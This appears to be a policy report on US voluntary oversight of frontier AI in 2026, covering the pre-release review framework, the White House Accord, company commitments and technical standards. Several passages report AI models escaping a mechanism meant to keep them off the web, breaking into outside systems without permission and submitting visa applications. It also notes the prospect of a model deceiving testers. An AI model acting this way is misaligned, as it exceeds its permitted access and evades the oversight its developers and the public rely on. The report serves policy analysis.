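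The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and the right had asked for its release. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest companies, because the White House had previewed the framework with a selected group and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

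The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. The government soon produced 132 pages, but had blacked out nearly everything of interest (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On October 30 it withheld another 30 records in full. According to the government's index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), one is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, and 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that could use a covered model before release.

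The government said it withheld the listed messages because the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose customers and officials clear them. The messages run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

Some of this should stay secret, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and the benchmark tasks might help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the length of the review, the duties of each side or the criteria for becoming a partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose access, and its published work has filled some of the gap left by CAISI's silence on American models.

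### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. A flawed benchmark might cover harmless models or miss a dangerous one, and if the benchmark is classified, the flaw could go unnoticed for a long time.

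Under the proposed remedy, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities. They work under government contracts that restrict outside work, so they do not rely on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

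The assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would be paying them. They could probably spot a badly designed benchmark, but they would be less able to resist an official who wanted a particular answer. They would also add work to a process that has only 30 days.

Publishing the partner criteria would be easier and might do more good, and it would reveal nothing about the benchmark. A rural hospital could find out whether it qualified, and a company that officials had turned down could cite the criteria to contest the decision.

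### The cryptography findings

Companies will sometimes volunteer very sensitive information. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

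The government was the first to go public, calling on December 2 for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics that do not share the older standards' weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are also restricting access to the research, as Ma reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026).

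Supporters of voluntary sharing hope for this kind of outcome. The government learned of a serious problem that it had no power to make the companies report, and it could warn others before the details became public. A rule might not have worked any faster, and a badly written one might have required a disclosure that helped attackers.

But the companies shared a finding rather than a model, and they did not mention the section 3 framework in their statement. Cooperation was also easy in this case because the companies needed to protect their own systems, and the flaws were in long-standing mathematics rather than in their products. A developer that caught its model deceiving testers just before a major launch would have much more to lose by telling the government.

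### How voluntary is it?

The programme counts as a non-regulatory option because a developer can legally decline to join. The events of June 2026 show why a developer might still hesitate to decline.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, even a foreign employee working in the United States, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use their hacking capabilities. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

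The Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5 on June 26, then lifted the controls on June 30. DW reported that Anthropic had by then agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, among other commitments.

OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, in its case at the government's request. At first, only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, could use the model. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable release process. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the company as acting under pressure from the administration.

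The letter to Anthropic was a legal command, so it falls outside the voluntary programme. The request to OpenAI had no legal force, but it came while Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was under export controls. The timing does not prove that OpenAI agreed out of fear, since it may have shared the government's concern, and Commerce had acted against Anthropic over a reported weakness, not a refusal to cooperate. Still, any developer that receives such a request would now have to consider what Commerce might do if the developer refused.

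Developers also have commercial reasons to take part. Those that join can supply their most important customers sooner, with the government's approval. Nolan reports an argument that leaving open-weight models out of the framework may push customers towards "government-approved" closed ones. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

Companies also take part because they fear legislation they would like less. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, for example, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, and companies can argue against such bills more easily if the voluntary programme appears to work. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become expected standards of care. After an accident, a company that had skipped the review might have to explain why its competitors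 had accepted it.

Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility of "soft mandates", in which officials use the review to obtain concessions they have no authority to demand. Officials could also widen or narrow the programme without public notice, because the threshold is classified.

Critics with different politics have concluded that the programme is already a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, called it a de facto involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

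The comparison to licensing goes somewhat too far, because the order doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a product, and open-weight developers can publish without any review. But the critics are right about the largest closed-model developers, which sell to customers around the world. For them, a polite request combined with a possible export-control letter can have much the same effect as a licence requirement.

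Courts may offer little protection against this combination, because brief pressure can achieve its purpose long before a court rules. Just Security argued that judges would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute, and Mayer Brown doubts that the Anthropic letter had a sound basis. Since 2009, Commerce had repeatedly advised that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but Commerce lifted the controls after only 18 days.

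### What developers pay and what a rule would give them

A developer's decision to join a voluntary programme shows that it expects no loss from joining only if it could stay out without penalty. Suppose that joining costs a developer $50 million, but it expects refusal to cost $200 million in lost contracts and delayed releases. It will join to avoid the larger loss, but it will still lose $50 million. Supporters of the programme therefore can't infer from participation alone that it costs developers nothing.

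Developers probably lose the most from delay. If a new model would add $5 million a day to a developer's profits, a full 30-day wait would cost it up to $150 million. The figure falls towards zero if the company would have spent the month on its own tests anyway. But officials have asked for models as close to launch as possible, which makes it harder to run the company's tests and the government's at the same time. Developers may also lose some internal use of the model, and they risk leaks of their trade secrets.

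The government would probably have to complete the full analysis under Executive Order 12866 to impose the same wait through a binding rule, but it has no such duty when a company agrees to wait.

An ordinary rule would also protect developers by requiring the agency to cite its statutory authority, publish a draft, answer significant public comments and apply the same terms to competing companies. A developer could ask a court to strike the rule down if the agency had exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

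Export controls are binding, but Congress exempted them from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic controls had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A frontier AI rule under a different statute would protect developers much better than another export-control letter.

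The ordinary process can take a year or more, during which several generations of models may appear, and it leaves the developer with a legal duty backed by penalties. Many companies would reasonably prefer an informal review, even a somewhat coercive one. The White House could make that review fairer without a mandate by publishing the framework's unclassified terms, setting a firm end date for each review, and giving companies written reasons when it asks them to wait. It could also promise not to treat a refusal to join as grounds for export controls.

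## Do AI companies keep voluntary commitments?

A voluntary commitment is a developer's promise to run its business in a certain way. Usually nobody in government checks whether the developer keeps it, whereas developers in the pre-release programme let officials examine their models. The White House has obtained two sets of commitments from leading AI companies, one beginning in 2023 and the other in September 2026. Outsiders have scored the companies on the older set, but the newer one is only two months old.

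### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" in the title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety.

The document is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or closely paraphrases most of it. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

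1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It watches areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not break into other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with real authority checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
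4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and those who check them, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks have long managed risk in a similar way, with a risk department watching the traders, auditors checking the risk department and a board committee overseeing them all. But government examiners can also order a bank to make changes if those layers fail, and the Accord gives nobody that power.

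*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before the signing. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

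The agreement was written quickly by one of the companies it covers, so it was unlikely to be demanding. It sets no deadline for having an auditor or a board committee, includes no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. It also doesn't define "frontier" or "independent", or specify a level of risk at which a company must delay a release. A company could give an auditor two weeks of limited access, receive an alarming report, and release the model while still working on the problems, without clearly violating the agreement.

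*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the Accord's practices, and that the leading developers' existing safeguards do not always work. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face had got around an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported a fourth case of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

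The internal team and the board committee could add more than the controls themselves. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them, depending on who sat on it and what they had the power to stop. The Accord lets the company decide both.

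### Has the government made the Accord binding?

The companies acknowledged that it might eventually "make sense to codify" the four layers in laws or regulations, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies said they would carry out the steps even without a legal requirement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that the administration was considering whether to turn the agreement into laws or regulations.

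Since then the administration has added supervision without adding legal duties. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

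The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Accord contains no promise to notify the government of anything, so companies that reported incidents promptly would be going beyond what they signed.

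Congress may apply more pressure after Democrats won control of both chambers in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts hearings and subpoenas about how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. As of early December, no federal statute or regulation appeared to require any of the Accord's four layers.

### How companies did on their 2023 promises

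The Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Five of the Accord's six signatories, all except xAI, had already made these commitments.

The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model). They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, publicly report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with major social problems.

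| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft | 6 |
| Main promise about models | Internal and external testing before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside check on the company's controls | None | An auditor or evaluator |
| Role for the board | None | An independent committee |
| Publication | A report on each major new model | None |
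| Security of model weights | An explicit promise | No explicit promise |
| Penalty | None | None |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that made the commitments. It breaks each of the eight commitments into specific criteria and looks for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was just over half. The seven original signatories averaged about 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45 percent.

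The companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This promise arguably mattered most for preventing catastrophic harm, because someone who steals the weights can strip out the safeguards.

The study graded public disclosure, so a company that protected its model weights well but said nothing about it would have scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private, but they could name a security standard they meet or publish an outside assessor's overall verdict without helping a thief. Some later signatories, such as Palantir, also build few or no frontier models, so parts of the pledge suited them poorly, which lowered the average score.

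High scores should be read as carefully as low ones, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. OpenAI published a long report on the risks of GPT-4 in March 2023 and began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in April, months before it made any promise to the White House. The study would rightly count such practices as compliance, but they are little evidence of what the promise achieved, and they belong in the baseline of a Circular A-4 analysis.

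More specific promises have also had a mixed record. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control far more capable AI. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported in 2024 that it had never received anything close to that amount. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised to be open about their safety testing. In 2025, Time reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the usual safety documentation, which it published only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. People could dispute whether the companies had kept these promises because each named a quantity or a document. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company had broken a promise to have "robust internal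 controls".

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had made the most demanding promise of any leading developer. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied the safeguards a model would need to its capabilities, and committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever the required safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without a unilateral commitment to pause.

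Anthropic dropped its flagship safety pledge mainly because of competition. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that such commitments made little sense while rivals were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that testing had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped.

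Suppose five developers are equally close to a dangerous capability, and a six-month pause would cost each of them $5 billion. If only one pauses, the others still reach the capability at about the same time, and the company that paused loses $5 billion and some of its influence. If all five pause, everyone gains six months to prepare. So each developer could sincerely want a joint pause and still refuse to pause alone.

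This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause mattered only if the company would keep it when pausing became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. It did so openly, and in exchange it offered regular public reports on the risks of its models, a published list of safety goals and more outside review. These measures can reveal a danger, but unlike the old policy, they do not commit the company in advance to stopping because of it.

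### Outside evaluators since the Accord

Two signatories have since announced detailed arrangements for outside evaluators. Anthropic said on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

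OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

METR had already shown what this kind of access can add. On October 20 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

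These arrangements are better than the Accord requires because the evaluators can publish their findings. But either developer could end or narrow an evaluator's access if the findings became embarrassing, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

Evaluators also need employees to speak frankly with them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute the company's account and fear that the firings have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less.

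The Accord does not deserve credit for all of this. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving government testers access since 2024, and in February Anthropic had promised more outside review. They might have made the same arrangements without the Accord.

### What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Researchers on pollution have spent decades on this problem of telling what a programme caused from what its members would have done anyway. Companies choose whether to join, and those that join differ from those that do not. A simple comparison of the two groups therefore mixes two things:

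observed gap = effect of joining + (what members would have done anyway − what non-members did).

Suppose that members of a programme cut their pollution by 23 percent and non-members by 5 percent, but the members had already ordered cleaner equipment that would have cut theirs by 20 percent anyway. The programme itself then accounts for only 3 points of the 18-point gap between the two groups, and the other 15 are selection bias.

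Voluntary programmes can also attract the worse performers in an industry. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canada's chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which its main American counterpart adopted in 1988. Members had to accept codes on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside checks and no real punishment for ignoring them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed roughly 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Some companies seem to have joined for the reputation and left the work of improving to others.

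Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later reached a similar result with a method designed to correct for selection. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about 69 percent. One plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI developers should be better at keeping promises to prevent failures that hurt their own business, such as agents that hack customers,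 than promises to prevent harms that fall mostly on strangers, with a pandemic as the extreme case.

The Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme appeared successful. Starting in 1991, it asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and industry met the final target a year early. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) corrected for companies choosing whether to join and still found that the programme had cut chemical companies' releases by about 28 percent between 1991 and 1993.

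Other economists later found a much smaller effect. In *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (2006), Gamper-Rabindran excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals that companies had to phase out by law anyway, and found that the programme had not reduced emissions of the rest in most of the industries she studied. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) concluded in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* that members' releases had largely continued a decline that was already under way. Measuring from 1988 also inflated the headline figure, because it counted three years of reductions from before the programme existed.

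*Reality Check* (Morgenstern and Pizer, 2007) collects case studies of voluntary programmes from the United States, Europe and Japan. The energy programmes typically delivered gains of roughly 5 percent over what would have happened otherwise, and none of the studies contained convincing evidence of dramatic improvement. The editors thought voluntary programmes were hard to justify where a government wants a major change in behaviour.

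The 5 percent figure does not transfer directly to frontier AI, since a programme for efficient boilers has little in common with one for dangerous models. But it is a reason to assume a small effect until there is evidence of a larger one. That evidence will be hard to get. The pollution researchers had thousands of plants to study and a public inventory of toxic releases that companies had to report by law. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen important developers, no natural group of non-members to compare them with and no agreed measure of safety.

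Some voluntary programmes work considerably better than these. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programmes. It found that those without explicit sanctions tended to attract the more polluting companies, while a forestry programme that could expel members did not. The threat of expulsion gave companies a reason to stay out if they did not intend to comply.

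The nuclear industry went further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams regularly inspect and grade every plant. As Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the utilities knew that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Chief executives see how their plants compare with their peers', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission serves as the institute's backstop, since it can shut a plant down.

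AI developers share some of that mutual dependence, because a catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring severe restrictions on all of them. But they don't yet have common inspections, comparable grades or a regulator to back these up. Outside evaluators could supply the first two if the companies let them use the same methods at every company and publish the results. The best-known successful example of self-regulation worked alongside a binding regime, so it is weak evidence that self-regulation can replace one.

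### When a broken promise is deception

A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company makes it publicly. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, the commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws.

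The commission has used this power mostly against companies that broke privacy promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 by accepting an order on its future conduct, then agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, so an AI company that broke a safety promise would probably face an order first and a large penalty only if it then broke the order.

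It would be easy to bring a deception case against an AI company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. It would be much harder to bring one against a company that hired a friendly auditor and gave it little access, since the Accord does not define independence. Anthropic's change of policy would be harder still to pursue, because the company announced it openly. A customer might have relied on the old promise, but changing a policy is not necessarily deceptive.

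Basu notes that Anthropic warned investors, in a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that reassured customers while warning investors in those terms would give a plaintiff useful evidence. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

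The easier a voluntary promise is to enforce, the more reason a company's lawyers have to keep it vague or leave it out, which somewhat weakens a policy of relying on such promises. A binding rule can avoid this problem by requiring companies to make the promise as well as punishing them for breaking it. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties if they fail to follow it.

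### When a shared promise is collusion

Promises that companies make together carry a different legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rival carmakers that agreed to produce fewer cars would almost certainly violate it. A court could see an agreement among AI developers to train fewer or weaker models in much the same way, even if their only aim was to prevent a disaster.

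In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the AI business of xAI's parent company SpaceX, all said that AI development needed to slow down. Their proposals depended on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued those three companies and Google, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

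The subscribers face a serious obstacle because companies can make similar public statements without having agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel conduct. Executives who each say they would slow down if the others did come closer to suggesting an agreement than executives who only warn about risk.

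If there were an agreement, good intentions might not protect it from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Government encouragement also offers limited protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and approved.

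Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for most of the Accord, since hiring an auditor or setting up a board committee does not restrict what a company sells. The regular meetings on standards need more care, particularly if the companies discuss when to release models.

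A joint pause is the hardest case for voluntary commitments. Anthropic has said in effect that it will not pause alone, and antitrust law makes it risky for the company to agree with its rivals to pause together. A statute or regulation requiring each company to pause could largely remove that legal risk for American developers, because they would not need a private agreement, but they would still worry about foreign developers.

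## Can voluntary technical standards do the work of a rule?

The White House Accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining independence or saying what the auditor should measure a company against. A technical standard could fill both gaps. It describes how to do something, such as secure a computer network, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether a company has done it. The signatories have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

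### Why companies follow standards that nobody enforces

Standards give companies shared definitions. If one developer counts a partial answer about a toxin as a successful jailbreak and another does not, nobody can compare their failure rates. In November NIST (2026) published a draft set of terms for attacks on AI systems, partly so that later standards would have "a common language".

Voluntary standards also make contracts cheaper. If ten AI suppliers each sell to fifty hospitals, and every hospital sends each supplier its own safety questionnaire, the suppliers have to answer 500 questionnaires. If the hospitals all accept certification to one standard instead, ten audits can replace most of that work, and a supplier without the certificate starts to lose sales.

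A company facing a negligence suit can cite its compliance with a recognised standard as evidence that it took reasonable care, but that evidence is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for two barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry lacked them too. A developer that followed a weak industry standard could lose in the same way.

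Insurers can offer cheaper cover to companies that meet a standard, as American fire insurers have done with electrical goods since the 1890s. Some insurers have instead moved towards refusing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Even a willing insurer has little reason to care about the largest harms. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and its model contributes to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the insurer pays for a thousandth of the damage. The developer can lose no more than it owns, and most of the victims are not its customers. Customers, courts and insurers therefore put the most pressure on developers to prevent moderate harms that someone can trace to a supplier.

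### Who writes the standards

NIST staff write the agency's AI guidance, usually after public comment, and an administration can tell them to change it. Voluntary consensus standards come from private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees include companies, governments and academics.

Federal law has favoured consensus standards since the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. OMB Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, sets out how agencies should apply the act. An agency that needs a technical standard for a regulation or a purchase must use a consensus standard unless that would be unlawful or impractical. If it uses a standard written only for the government instead, it must tell OMB why. A body that writes consensus standards must be open to interested parties, keep any one interest from dominating, follow due process,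 hear appeals and seek general agreement.

Relying on voluntary standards saves the government drafting costs, brings in people who know the technology, and lets companies use the same standard abroad. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, and several generations of frontier models appear in that time. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to every meeting, while few public-interest groups can.

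The classified cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is close to the opposite of a consensus standard, because developers cannot read it and so cannot follow it. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order does have agencies consult NIST on the benchmark.

### What a frontier developer would have to do

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* dates from January 2023 and covers all kinds of AI. An organisation that uses it assigns responsibility for risk, works out how a system could cause harm, measures those risks and acts on the results. A 2024 supplement, the generative AI profile, adds actions for models that produce text and images, and lists help with biological and chemical weapons as a risk. NIST is revising the main framework. One White House instruction, cited in a notice now in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework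 1.0* (2023), is to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not address catastrophic risk.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is much closer to the subject. Its seven objectives are to identify the risk of misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor misuse afterwards and disclose how the company manages the risk.

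Before training a model, a developer would write "threat profiles" that identify possible attackers, the chain of tasks each would need to complete to cause harm, and the tasks on which the model might help. The developer would then estimate how much the model adds to the tools each attacker already has. After training, it could begin with cheap tests and move to expensive, realistic ones if the results were worrying or unclear. It would also hire a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and compare their time and skill with a real attacker's.

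The most demanding recommendation concerns model theft. If a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the developer should build it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and should "adjust or halt further development" if that risk rises. The recommendation resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, but covers only security.

The guidelines leave the acceptable level of risk to each developer. If two companies got identical results on a bioweapons test and only one released its model, both would have followed the guidelines. The guidelines also don't cover accidental harm, which excludes the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA issued ten voluntary practices for such incidents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

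NIST took comments on this second draft of the misuse guidelines until March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In early December 2026, NIST still listed no later version among CAISI's publications. CAISI has since turned to narrower documents on testing. One of them, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), deals with "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for AI.)

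The main consensus standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. A company that adopts it must set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An accredited outside auditor can certify compliance. The standard governs how a company manages AI but does not limit a model's capabilities.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Its models still broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. These break-ins don't show that the company violated the standard, but a buyer should not treat the certificate as a finding that the models are safe.

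| Document | Type | Main task for a developer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST guidance | Run a general process for managing AI risk | In use since 2023; under revision |
| Misuse-risk guidelines | NIST guidance | Assess and reduce deliberate misuse | Second draft from January 2025; no final version |
| Uplift evaluation practices | NIST guidance | Measure how much a model helps its users | First draft; comments due February 22, 2027 |
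| ISO/IEC 42001 | Consensus standard | Maintain an AI management system | Published in 2023; certification available |

### The Cybersecurity Framework as a precedent

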